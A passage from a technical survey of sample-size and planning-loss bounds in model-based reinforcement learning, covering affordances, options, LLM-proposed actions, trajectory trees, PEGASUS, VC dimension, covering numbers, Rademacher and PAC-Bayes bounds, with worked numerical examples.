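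With only 25 to 200 trajectories, the loss was lowest at an intermediate threshold, because very strict thresholds excluded useful actions and very loose ones left the planner with many poorly estimated pairs. With more data, the loss fell and larger affordance sets did better. The paper presents these results as support for its theorem, but the published formula has no term that rises as the set shrinks. The repaired bound includes such a term, the restriction loss, and also implies that larger sets become better as data accumulate.

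The test supports only the general shape of the repaired bound. Two hundred trajectories contain 2,000 transitions, or about 1.4 for each of the 1,444 state-action pairs on a full grid. At a discount of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, but the estimation term for the unrestricted class would be about 2,700 even if the samples were evenly spread. The experiment also measured loss as the square root of the sum of squared losses over states, while the theorem bounds the loss at the worst state.

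The affordance sets in this test came from the true transition probabilities, so they were independent of the sampled data, as the repaired bound requires. But an agent that knew these probabilities would not need to learn a model.

Restricting actions had two other benefits that the bound does not measure. Planning was faster, especially on grids larger than 15 by 15, because the planner had fewer actions to compare. In a continuous environment with a wall, the restriction also made the model easier to learn. A neural network that only had to predict possible moves could learn the simple rule that the agent's position changes by the size of the move. With the simplest type of model, the average error in the predicted move was 0.038, compared with 0.065 for a model that also had to predict collisions.

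### Actions that last several steps

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to options. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to a given street corner. It has an internal policy and a rule for when to stop. An option's intent is a distribution over whole trajectories or, in a simpler version, over where and when the option ends. An affordance set then contains state-option pairs.

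The simpler version of their planning-loss bound has the same form as before. The largest reward of a single step becomes the largest total reward of an option, and the discount becomes the largest expected discount over an option's duration. Suppose every option lasts exactly five steps, rewards are at most 1 per step and the one-step discount is 0.9. The discount per option is then $0.9^5=0.59$, and an option can earn at most 4.1. The factor in front of the square root falls from 200 to

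$$\frac{2\times4.1}{(1-0.59)^2}\approx49.$$

The values still range up to 10. The improvement comes from the other horizon factor, because model errors accumulate over fewer decisions. The bound compares the planner with the best policy over the given options, so it excludes any additional loss from acting only through these options.

The proof repeats the argument from 2020, including the step that requires an optimal policy to remain allowed. Single-step actions are a special case of options, so the counterexample also applies to the simpler version. The counterexample also contradicts a second theorem in the paper, under which the total number of samples needed for accurate option values is proportional to the number of allowed pairs. With the largest summed difference, that theorem would guarantee an error of at most 4 in the value of $a_2$, given enough samples. The true value of $a_2$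 is 8.9, but its learned value is 0 because the planner can never take $a_1$ afterwards.

Khetarpal and colleagues tested the approach on Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They provided three options for each of the 25 cells: driving there, picking up a passenger there, and dropping one off there. These 75 options make 37,500 state-option pairs. Removing the options that only drive somewhere leaves 25,000 pairs. A much stricter set keeps only pick-ups and drop-offs at the four possible destinations, which leaves eight options per state, or 4,000 pairs.

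They applied the restriction at different stages and ran each setting with four random seeds:

| Where the restriction applied | Result |
|---|---|
| Data collection and model learning, 4,000 pairs | Much faster learning |
| Data collection and model learning, 25,000 pairs | No significant difference |
| Planning only | No improvement |
| All stages, 4,000 pairs | Best results |

Restricting only planning failed, even though it makes the planner choose from fewer policies while the data stay the same, which is the effect the logarithm in the bound describes. In Taxi, the logarithm of the class size falls from about 2,160 to 1,040 when each state keeps eight options, which lowers the estimation term by about 30 per cent. Concentrating a fixed number of samples on 4,000 pairs instead of 37,500 gives each pair about nine times as many samples, and this alone lowers the term by 67 per cent. The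 calculation assumes a separate estimate for each pair, whereas the experiment used linear models that shared information between pairs. The restriction also excluded little of value, since the taxi could still pick up the passenger and drop them at the destination.

Khetarpal and colleagues also trained a classifier alongside the model to predict which options would achieve the intents. The resulting set had only about 2,000 pairs and again sped up learning. The repaired bound does not apply directly to such a set, because the set depends on the data.

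### Allowed actions proposed by a language model

Defining intents and checking them by hand is hard in a large environment. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to propose the allowed actions instead. They tested this with a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks on a table. The language model received a description of the table and general rules, for example that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. It then listed suitable actions and predicted what each would do.

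Their theorem concerns how many attempts a search takes. Suppose a task needs $L$ actions in the right order, and an agent tries random sequences of $L$ actions until one succeeds. If there are $N$ possible actions and only one sequence succeeds, this takes $N^L$ attempts on average. If the agent chooses only from $k$ proposed actions, the average is $k^L$, provided the proposals include every necessary action. If any is missing, the agent never succeeds. For five steps, going from 20 possible actions to four proposed ones reduces the expected number of attempts from 3.2 million to 1,024.

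To prevent this, the agent can sometimes choose an action that was not on the list. The best probability for doing so depends on the task, which the agent doesn't know in advance. The proposed algorithm therefore draws a new probability before each sequence, from $2L+3$ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that the expected number of attempts is at most $e(2L+3)$ times the number with the best fixed probability for each task, where $e\approx2.72$. For five steps, this factor is about 35. In the example, the actual costs are lower:

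| Expected attempts | All five actions proposed | One of the five missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 1,024 | Infinite |
| Best fixed probability | 1,024 | 50,000 |
| Randomly drawn probability | about 5,300 | about 135,000 |
| All 20 actions equally likely | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

This guarantee limits how long the agent searches before it succeeds, while a planning-loss bound limits how much reward the chosen policy loses. The guarantee compares the algorithm with other random searches that use the same proposals, and it includes neither the number of samples nor the error in the learned model. The proof assumes that the agent can tell whether a sequence has succeeded. If the agent searches inside an inaccurate model, a sequence may succeed there and fail on the real table. Both theories address the restriction loss, the repaired bound by adding it as a term and the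 search algorithm by not permanently excluding any action.

The tabletop experiments did not use this safeguard, since the search considered only the proposed actions. The task was to move the blocks close together, with a budget of four simulated searches. With three blocks, the agent that used proposals finished in five steps on average. An agent that considered every action, with the same kind of language model predicting the outcomes, never finished within its limit of ten steps. With a program that correctly listed the allowed actions, the average fell to two steps, so mistakes in the language model's proposals noticeably increased the number of steps.

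Khetarpal and colleagues measured the average reward on the simulated table with more blocks. With five blocks, it was 1.56 with proposals and 0.79 without. With seven, it was 0.21 with proposals and −0.84 without. Each average comes from only four random seeds, and the standard deviation for seven blocks with proposals was 0.62, about three times the average. The agent with proposals also benefited from the hand-written rules, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of considering fewer actions. In a separate three-block test, the researchers gave the search a perfect simulator and varied the accuracy of the list of allowed actions. When the list was wrong, the search did not succeed within its budget, even though every prediction was correct.

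## Infinite policy classes and sampled trajectories

Suppose the machine's operator reads a temperature sensor and follows the rule "run slow above $\theta$ degrees, otherwise run fast". There is one such policy for every real number $\theta$, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is infinite and the basic bound gives no guarantee. But if the data contain 100 temperature readings, all thresholds between two neighbouring readings lead to the same actions, so the policies behave in at most 101 different ways on these readings. Bounds for infinite classes therefore replace the number of policies with a measure of how differently the policies can behave on sampled data.

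### Reusable trajectories

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, applied this idea to planning with a simulator. They allow infinitely many states, and the agent may see only part of the current state (a partially observable MDP, or POMDP). A policy chooses actions based on the history of observations, actions and rewards. For example, an elevator simulator may track every waiting passenger, but the controller must act using only the record of which call buttons people have pressed. They compare policies by their value from a fixed start state.

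Simulating each policy separately takes a number of runs proportional to the number of policies, because runs of one policy are little help in evaluating another that soon takes different actions. Kearns and colleagues instead sample trajectory trees, which every policy can share. From the start state, they call the simulator once for each action, which gives one sampled next state and reward per action. They repeat this from each sampled state, down to a depth of $H$ steps. A deterministic policy follows a single path through the tree, and the discounted rewards on that path add up to its return. Averaging the returns over $m$ independent trees estimates the policy's value.

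For each policy, the returns on different trees are independent and lie between 0 and $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For a finite class, the union bound then gives a number of trees proportional to $(V_{\max}/\varepsilon)^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$, with no explicit dependence on the number of states. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this number grows with the square of the effective horizon instead of the fourth power, because the method averages whole returns and has no one-step errors to accumulate.

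However, the trees are very large. With two actions, a tree of depth $H$ has about $2^{H+1}$ nodes. For a discount of 0.9, rewards up to 1, 1,024 policies and a failure probability of 0.05, about 8,500 trees of depth 36 are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1, but each tree has 137 billion nodes. Simulating every policy separately would take only 313 million steps in total. At this depth, full trees need fewer simulator calls only if the class has more than about four billion policies.

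Kearns and colleagues therefore suggest growing the trees lazily, adding a node only when a policy under evaluation reaches it. A search that gradually improves one policy then needs at most 36 simulator calls per tree for each policy it tries.

### VC dimension

Kearns and colleagues extend the guarantee to infinite classes using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from supervised learning. With two actions, a policy class shatters a set of histories if, for every way of assigning an action to each history, some policy in the class takes those actions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The temperature rule has VC dimension 1, because no threshold makes the machine run slow at 60 degrees and fast at 80.

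Kearns and colleagues note that the VC dimension equals the number of parameters for policies that compare a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bounds the VC dimension of richer classes. Up to constants, it is at most $2^L\ln d$ for decision trees of depth $L$ on $d$ variables, and $Lp\ln p$ for neural networks with $L$ layers, $p$ parameters and piecewise linear units.

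A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(ek/d)^d$ different patterns of actions on $k\ge d$ histories. With $d=5$ and 1,000 histories, this is about $5\times10^{13}$, compared with $10^{301}$ conceivable patterns. Now consider $m$ trajectory trees, which have about $m2^{H+1}$ nodes. Two policies can have different returns on a tree only if they take different actions at one of its nodes. The number of different lists of returns is therefore at most $(em2^{H+1}/d)^d$, and its logarithm is

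$$d\left[\ln\frac{em}{d}+(H+1)\ln2\right].$$

The trees grow exponentially with depth, but this logarithm grows only linearly. For $d=5$ and the 8,500 trees above, the logarithm is about 170, of which 128 comes from the size of the trees.

A union bound over these lists is not yet valid, because the lists depend on the sampled trees. The classical solution is to imagine a second batch of $m$ trees. If some policy's average on the first batch is far from its true value, its average on the second is probably close to that value, so the two averages probably differ. It is therefore enough to show that the two averages are close for every policy. We can pair each tree in the first batch with one in the second and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which tree belongs to which batch. This does not change the distribution of the data. With all $2m$ trees fixed, the class produces only finitely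 many lists of returns, and the coin tosses do not affect these lists. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the tosses for each list, and a union bound covers all the lists.

The resulting theorem requires

$$m=O\left(\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left[H\cdot\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)+\ln\frac1\delta\right]\right)$$

trees. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value of every policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the policy with the best average return is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. Since the necessary depth $H$ is itself roughly proportional to the effective horizon, $m$ grows with about the third power of the effective horizon. (The inequality in the proof actually gives an extra factor of $\ln(V_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ on the first term. A sharper inequality, which *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses for policy classes,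 removes it.)

With more than two actions, Kearns and colleagues write each action as a string of $b$ bits and let the agent choose one bit at a time, so the horizon becomes $bH$. Going from two actions to four therefore doubles the factor $H$ in the theorem and roughly squares the size of each tree. The VC dimension is now that of the bit-by-bit policies. For policies that randomise, each state includes an extra random number between 0 and 1, and the policy takes the first action if this number is below the probability it assigns to that action. Given the number, the choice is deterministic, so the theorem applies.

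The method also works with a simulator that can only start from the start state and take random actions, but with many more trajectories. To evaluate a policy, the planner averages the returns of the trajectories in which every random action matches the policy's choice. With two actions, a trajectory of $H$ steps matches with probability $2^{-H}$. The number of trajectories in the theorem grows with $2^H$ for finite classes and with $4^H$ for infinite ones.

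These results also apply to restrictions on models. If a planner considers only models from a restricted family, its policy class consists of the policies that are optimal in at least one of those models, and the complexity of that class determines how many samples the planner needs.

### PEGASUS: fixing the random numbers

A trajectory tree contains sampled outcomes for every possible sequence of actions, although each policy uses only one path. The *PEGASUS* method (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first published in 2000) avoids the trees by fixing the random numbers used to generate the outcomes.

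A computer simulator usually produces chance events by calling a random number generator. PEGASUS requires a simulator that takes these random numbers as input, so that the next state is a function $g(s,a,p)$ of the state, the action and a number $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the machine example, running fast could cause a fault whenever $p\le0.5$ and running slow whenever $p\le0.1$. A scenario is a start state and a list of these numbers, one for each step. The scenario and the policy together determine the entire trajectory. The planner averages each policy's return over the same $m$ scenarios, just as the 1,000 callers were all scored on the same 100 coin tosses.

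Once the scenarios are drawn, the estimated value is a deterministic function of the policy, and the planner can maximise it with any standard optimisation method. Evaluating one policy on 8,500 scenarios of 36 steps takes about 306,000 simulated steps. With two actions, the proof for trajectory trees also applies to scenarios, because each scenario compactly describes a whole tree in which all branches at the same depth share a random number. The number of scenarios needed depends polynomially on the VC dimension and the effective horizon, but not on the number of states or the complexity of the environment.

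With infinitely many actions, this guarantee can fail even for the simplest policies. In Ng and Jordan's counterexample, every action from the start state leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The class contains only policies that always take the same action, so every policy has value 0. In the simulator, action $i$ gives −1 when the random number $p$ falls in a set $U_i$ of total length one half, and 1 otherwise. The sets $U_1,U_2,\dots$ include every finite union of intervals with rational endpoints that has this length. For any finite sample of random numbers, some $U_i$ contains none of them. The corresponding action earns 1 in every scenario, so its estimated value is 1 however many scenarios there are. A simulator that gave −1 whenever $p\le0.5$, for every action, would describe the same environment without this problem.

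The guarantee for infinite action sets therefore restricts the policies and the simulator together. For each policy, $g(s,\pi(s),p)$ is a function of the state and the random number. Ng and Jordan assume that the states are points in a cube and that the functions giving each coordinate of the next state form a class of bounded pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. They also assume that the functions and the reward are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant $B$ times the change in the input. Over $H$ steps, a small difference can grow by a factor of $B^H$. The number of scenarios depends on this factor only through its logarithm, $H\ln B$, and so remains polynomial in the horizon.

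Many simulators break these conditions, for example when the reward is 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Ng and Jordan sketch an extension to some discontinuous rewards.

In their first experiment, an agent crossed a 5 by 5 grid while seeing only which neighbouring squares were walls. There were eight possible observations and four actions, so the planner could try all 65,536 policies. It found good policies with surprisingly few scenarios. Scrambling the random numbers inside the simulator makes $g$ more complicated without changing the environment. This gave slightly worse results, as expected from the theory.

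The second experiment used a simulated bicycle with continuous actions and a goal one kilometre away. The policy had 30 weights, and the planner used 30 scenarios. In ten trials, the median distance ridden was between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres, whereas policies from an earlier method had typically ridden about 7 kilometres. The theory does not explain this success. With 30 scenarios and a failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of a quarter of the range of returns, even for a single policy chosen in advance. The large penalty for falling over also makes the reward discontinuous.

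### Covering numbers

Policies with continuous parameters allow another reduction to a finite class. An $\eta$-cover of a class is a finite set of policies such that every policy in the class is within distance $\eta$ of one of them. The covering number $N(\eta)$ is the size of the smallest such cover. *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* uses its logarithm, the metric entropy, in place of the VC dimension because it is a more refined measure. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a class of VC dimension $d$ has a metric entropy of at most a constant times $d\ln(1/\eta)$.

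As an example, we can group the states of the ten-state problem into five pairs and let one parameter per pair set the probability of taking the first action. The class has five parameters, each between 0 and 1, and contains infinitely many policies. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards up to 1, changing every parameter by at most $\eta$ changes a policy's value by at most $100\eta$. This is because the change moves at most $\eta$ of probability at each step between two actions whose values differ by at most 10, and the discounted number of steps is 10. The bound holds in the true environment and in any learned model.

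Dividing the range of each parameter into $k$ equal intervals and keeping only the midpoints gives a grid of $k^5$ policies. Every policy in the class is within $1/(2k)$ of some grid policy in each parameter. The logarithm of the grid's size is $5\ln k$. With $d$ parameters and accuracy $\eta = 1/(2k)$, it is $d\ln(1/(2\eta))$.

The basic proof applies to the policies on the grid. Any other policy has a neighbour on the grid whose true value differs by at most $50/k$, and likewise for its value in the learned model. Its value error is therefore at most $100/k$ larger than its neighbour's. Step 1 of the basic proof doubles this, so with a failure probability of 0.05 the estimation error is at most

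$$\frac{200}{k}+200\sqrt{\frac{\ln800+5\ln k}{2n}}.$$

(As before, this may hold only on average over a start distribution.) With 100,000 samples per pair, the terms are:

| Grid values per parameter | Logarithm of grid size | Discretisation error | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 0.0002 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

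The grid exists only in the proof, so we can make it as fine as we like. If $k$ grows with $\sqrt n$, the discretisation error shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, while the logarithm grows only by $\tfrac d2\ln n$. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) uses a finer cover, with accuracy $n^{-3/2}$. For $p$ parameters in a region of diameter $\Gamma$, this cover needs at most $(3n^{3/2}\Gamma)^p$ points, so its logarithm grows only as $p\ln n$.

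Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, use a cover to let an exploring agent reuse old data. They assume that transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of $d_\phi$ known features. The policies are log-linear, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_x$ policy features. The agent estimates values from trajectories that its earlier policies collected. Those policies, and the estimated values themselves, depend on the same data, so the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. At accuracy $\Delta$, the policies add at most

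$$d_x\ln\left(1+\frac{8HR_\theta}{\Delta}\right)$$

to the logarithm of the cover, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $R_\theta$ bounds the size of the policy's weights. A second term covers the estimated values.

Over $K$ episodes, the discretisation adds an error of order $K\Delta$. Lin and colleagues set $\Delta=H/K$, so this error stays at order $H$, no larger than the statistical error already in the bound. With $H=10$, $K=10{,}000$ and $R_\theta=1{,}000$, each policy feature adds about 18 to the logarithm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent needs

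$$\frac{(d_\phi^4+d_\phi^2d_x)H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories. If it collected fresh data for every policy, the proof would not need to cover the policies, but the number of trajectories would grow with $1/\varepsilon^4$. Both guarantees also include an error from forcing each updated policy into log-linear form, which more data alone do not remove. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the approach to other objectives, such as visiting states as evenly as possible.

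### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension and covering numbers describe a class before any data arrive. Rademacher complexity depends on the sample. For a class $F$ of functions and data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(x_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It measures how closely the best function in the class can follow random signs. The signs play the same role as the coin tosses that assigned trees to batches. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the signs average out.

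In the earlier example with 1,000 rooms, each with one rewarded and one unrewarded action, some policy collects reward only in the sampled rooms whose sign is positive. With 100 samples, the complexity at the start state is about 4.3. Twice this is 8.6, slightly more than the actual error of about 8.1 for the policy that had memorised the sample. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gave a width of 16.8. If the reward were only 0.01 per step, the complexity would be 100 times smaller, but the number of policies would be the same.

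Jiang and colleagues used this measure in a second theorem on the planning discount, in which the planner estimates the rewards as well as the transitions. For each policy $\pi$, they define the function

$$f^\pi(r,s')=r+\gamma V_M^\pi(s'),$$

and $F$ contains one such function for every deterministic policy. Let $D_{s,a}$ be the $n$ observed pairs of reward and next state for action $a$ in state $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planning loss is at most the first term of their earlier bound, for the cost of a shorter horizon, plus

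$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(2\max_{s,a}\hat{\mathcal R}_{D_{s,a}}(F)+\frac{3R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4|S||A|/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

The proof first differs from the basic one at the third step, where a standard theorem bounds the error of all functions in $F$ at once by twice the complexity plus the square-root term. The union bound therefore has to cover only the state-action pairs.

When rewards are unknown, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all $|A|^{|S|}$ policies still work without Rademacher complexity, because observed rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ keep each sampled value in the same range as before. However, the union bound can no longer be restricted to the smaller class $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$, since a policy that is optimal for the estimated rewards may not belong to it.

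The new bound can also be looser than the basic one. In the ten-state example with 10,000 samples per pair, the basic bound is 5.2, while the last term of the new bound alone is 11.5, more than the largest possible loss. With two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the new bound can improve on the one obtained by counting all deterministic policies only if there are at least 115 states, even with zero Rademacher complexity.

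The planner cannot calculate the bound from its data, because the functions in $F$ depend on the true values $V_M^\pi$. The sample provides only the points at which these functions are evaluated. Learned values can't replace the true values, for the same reason as in step 3 of the basic proof. Jiang and colleagues could compute the complexity in their experiments because they generated the environments themselves.

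They did this for 10,000 random problems with 2 to 20 samples per pair, and the average complexity rose steadily with the planning discount. They left a proof to future work, but a small example shows that the complexity does not always rise. Suppose every action from the start state leads to a room where the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or one step later, and earns nothing afterwards. The two choices are worth 1 and $\gamma$ in the room, so the complexity is proportional to $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. It is highest at a discount of 0.5 and falls towards zero as the discount approaches 1. The estimation part of the bound still rises here because the theorem divides the complexity by $1-\gamma$. A general proof would have to consider this ratio instead of the complexity alone.

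### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The union bound in the basic proof gives every policy the same share of the failure probability, but the shares only have to add up to $\delta$. Before seeing the data, the planner can choose a prior $p$, which assigns each policy a weight so that the weights sum to at most 1, and allow policy $\pi$ a failure probability of $\delta p(\pi)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value error of every policy is then at most

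$$w(\pi)=\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)+\ln(1/p(\pi))}{2n}}.$$

The term $\ln(1/p(\pi))$ replaces $\ln|\Pi|$. The result reduces to the basic bound when the weights $p(\pi)$ are all equal. Allowing unequal weights extends it to countably infinite policy classes.

In the ten-state example, suppose 32 of the 1,024 policies are standard procedures that the operator expects to work well. If they share half of the total weight, each has weight 1/64, and each of the others has weight 1/1,984. With 10,000 samples per pair, the loss bound falls from 5.2 to 4.7 if both the best policy and the chosen one are standard procedures, and rises to 5.3 if neither is. A poor prior raises the bound only slightly here because the bound depends on the weights, as on the number of policies, only through a logarithm.

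The loss bound is $w(\pi_\Pi)+w(\hat\pi)$, so a planner that maximises only the estimated value may choose a policy with a small prior weight and a large possible error. If it instead maximises $V_{\hat M}^\pi-w(\pi)$, with the value measured from a start state or averaged over a start distribution, the loss is at most $2w(\pi_\Pi)$, which depends only on the prior weight of the best policy.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

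With continuous parameters, a spread-out prior gives each individual policy a weight of zero, which makes $\ln(1/p(\pi))$ infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving a guarantee for distributions over policies. The planner fixes a prior distribution $\mu$, sees the data, and then chooses a distribution $\rho$, called the posterior, from which it draws its policy. The price of this choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

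$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\pi)}{\mu(\pi)}\right],$$

which is zero if $\rho=\mu$ and equals $\ln(1/\mu(\pi))$ if $\rho$ puts all its weight on one policy. For $m$ independent scenarios with returns between 0 and $V_{\max}$, a standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[V(\pi)]\ge\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[\hat V(\pi)]-V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

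Here $V$ and $\hat V$ are the true and estimated values over the simulated number of steps.

The class in the earlier example has five parameters between 0 and 1. If the prior is uniform and the planner draws its policy uniformly from a good region in which each parameter varies by 0.1, the divergence is $5\ln10\approx11.5$. With 8,500 scenarios and a largest value of 10, the true average value is then at most about 0.34 below the estimate. The bound needs neither a cover nor a smoothness assumption. But if the good policies occupied a much smaller region, the planner would have to accept either a larger divergence or a worse average. Steier reports that PAC-Bayes bounds help most when the class is large but its good policies lie close together.

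The basic inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and reinforcement learning often violates both assumptions. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) points out that the framework can use concentration inequalities for dependent data, such as the successive states of a Markov chain. The prior can also come from earlier tasks or trajectories, which lowers the divergence if those data already favor the right region of the policy class. This resembles using part of the samples to shortlist policies, except that the earlier data only reweight the policies and do not exclude any.

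Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, uses a PAC-Bayes bound to train policies from logged data in contextual bandits, where the agent sees a context, such as a user's history, and makes a single decision. Estimates of a new policy's value can vary greatly when the logs rarely contain the actions it prefers. Aouali smooths the estimates to reduce this variation, then applies pessimism, favouring policies whose value is high even after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty comes from the PAC-Bayes analysis and works with standard stochastic optimisation. In experiments, the resulting policies performed better than those from existing methods.

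## Planning over all policies without paying for their number

An unrestricted planner chooses among all $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, so $\ln|\Pi|=|S|\ln|A|$. This logarithm is 6.9 for ten states and two actions, but about 2,303 for 1,000 states and ten actions. In the larger problem, with a discount of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the basic bound requires about 46 million samples per state-action pair to limit the loss to 1. It would require 258,000 if the class contained a single policy. Other proofs avoid counting policies, and the sharpest bounds they give nearly match a limit that holds for every learning method.

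### Counting sets of states instead of policies

One alternative is to ignore policies and bound the error of each estimated next-state distribution as a whole. The usual measure is the total absolute error from the simulation lemma, also called the L1 error and written $\|\hat P-P\|_1$. For this problem, *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) uses an inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved:

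$$\Pr\left(\|\hat P-P\|_1\ge\varepsilon\right)\le(2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The proof is another union bound. Let $B$ be the set of next states whose sample frequency exceeds their true probability. The excess probability inside $B$ equals the shortfall outside it, so the L1 error is twice the excess in $B$. For a set fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of at least $\varepsilon/2$ to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $B$ depends on the sample, the proof sums this bound over all sets of states except the empty set and the full set, which never have an excess.

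If the L1 error is small, the learned model is accurate for every policy at once, because the average of any value function changes by at most half the L1 error times the range of the values. The first two steps of the basic proof then limit the planning loss to

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\ln2+\ln(|S||A|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound counts sets of states instead of policies, which replaces the basic bound's $|S|\ln|A|$ with $|S|\ln2$. It is never larger than the basic bound for the class of all deterministic policies. In the example with 1,000 states and ten actions, it requires 11.4 million samples per pair, a quarter as many as the basic bound.

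The number of samples per pair still grows in proportion to the number of states. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter inequalities for the L1 error, but no inequality can remove this growth, because the error itself grows with the number of states. With 10,000 samples, the L1 error is typically about 0.025 for ten equally likely states and about 0.25 for 1,000. Since there are $|S||A|$ pairs to sample, the total number of samples is proportional to $|S|^2|A|$, the number of unknown transition probabilities. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) describes this growth with $|S|^2$ as the result of a naive argument from uniform convergence.

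### Using only the optimal value function

The third proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single function, the true optimal value function $V^*$, which is fixed before sampling although the planner doesn't know it. The union bound has to cover only the state-action pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair satisfies

$$\gamma\left|\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right]V^*(s')\right|\le e,\qquad e=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

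Let $Q^*$ be the Q-function of the optimal policy in the true environment, and let $\hat Q^*$ and $\hat V^*$ be the optimal Q-function and value function in the learned model. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

$$\hat Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P-P\right]V^*(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P\left[\hat V^*(s')-V^*(s')\right].$$

Let $E$ be the largest error of $\hat Q^*$ for any pair. The first sum is at most $e$ in size. The optimal value of a state is the largest of its Q-values, and if no Q-value is off by more than $E$, neither is the largest one. The second sum is therefore at most $\gamma E$, which gives $E\le e+\gamma E$ and

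$$E\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues give a version of this inequality with a constant twice as large. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, call the inequality crude and use it as a starting point for a better one.

So far the proof has bounded the error of an estimate, and the last step turns this into a bound on the planning loss. In each state, the planner takes the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat Q^*$, while the optimal action is $a^*$. The estimate for $\hat a$ may be too high by $E$ and the estimate for $a^*$ too low by $E$, so

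$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,\hat a)\le2E.$$

This is the loss from choosing $\hat a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The planner's policy goes on to make similar mistakes in later states, so its largest loss $D$ satisfies $D\le2E+\gamma D$. Therefore

$$D\le\frac{2E}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of policies, but it has one more horizon factor because wrong actions accumulate. The basic proof avoids this factor by comparing the values of whole policies.

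The earlier example with 1,000 rooms shows why the proof doesn't need uniform convergence. With 100 samples from the start state, the learned model overvalues one policy by at least 8.1. But every room has the same optimal value, so sampling causes no error in the average of $V^*$, and a planner that chooses the best action in every room loses nothing. The last step of the proof requires the planner's policy to be optimal in the learned model from every state, which rules out the overvalued policy because it fails in at least 900 rooms.

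### Which proof gives the smallest bound

The bound from $V^*$ is smaller than the basic bound when

$$\ln|\Pi|>\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}-1\right).$$

At a discount of 0.9, the bracket equals 80. For ten states and two actions, the left side is 6.9 and the right side is 535, so the policy union bound is better. For 1,000 states and ten actions, the left side is 2,303 and the right side is 1,032, so the proof with $V^*$ is better. The table gives the samples per pair that each proof requires for a loss of at most 1:

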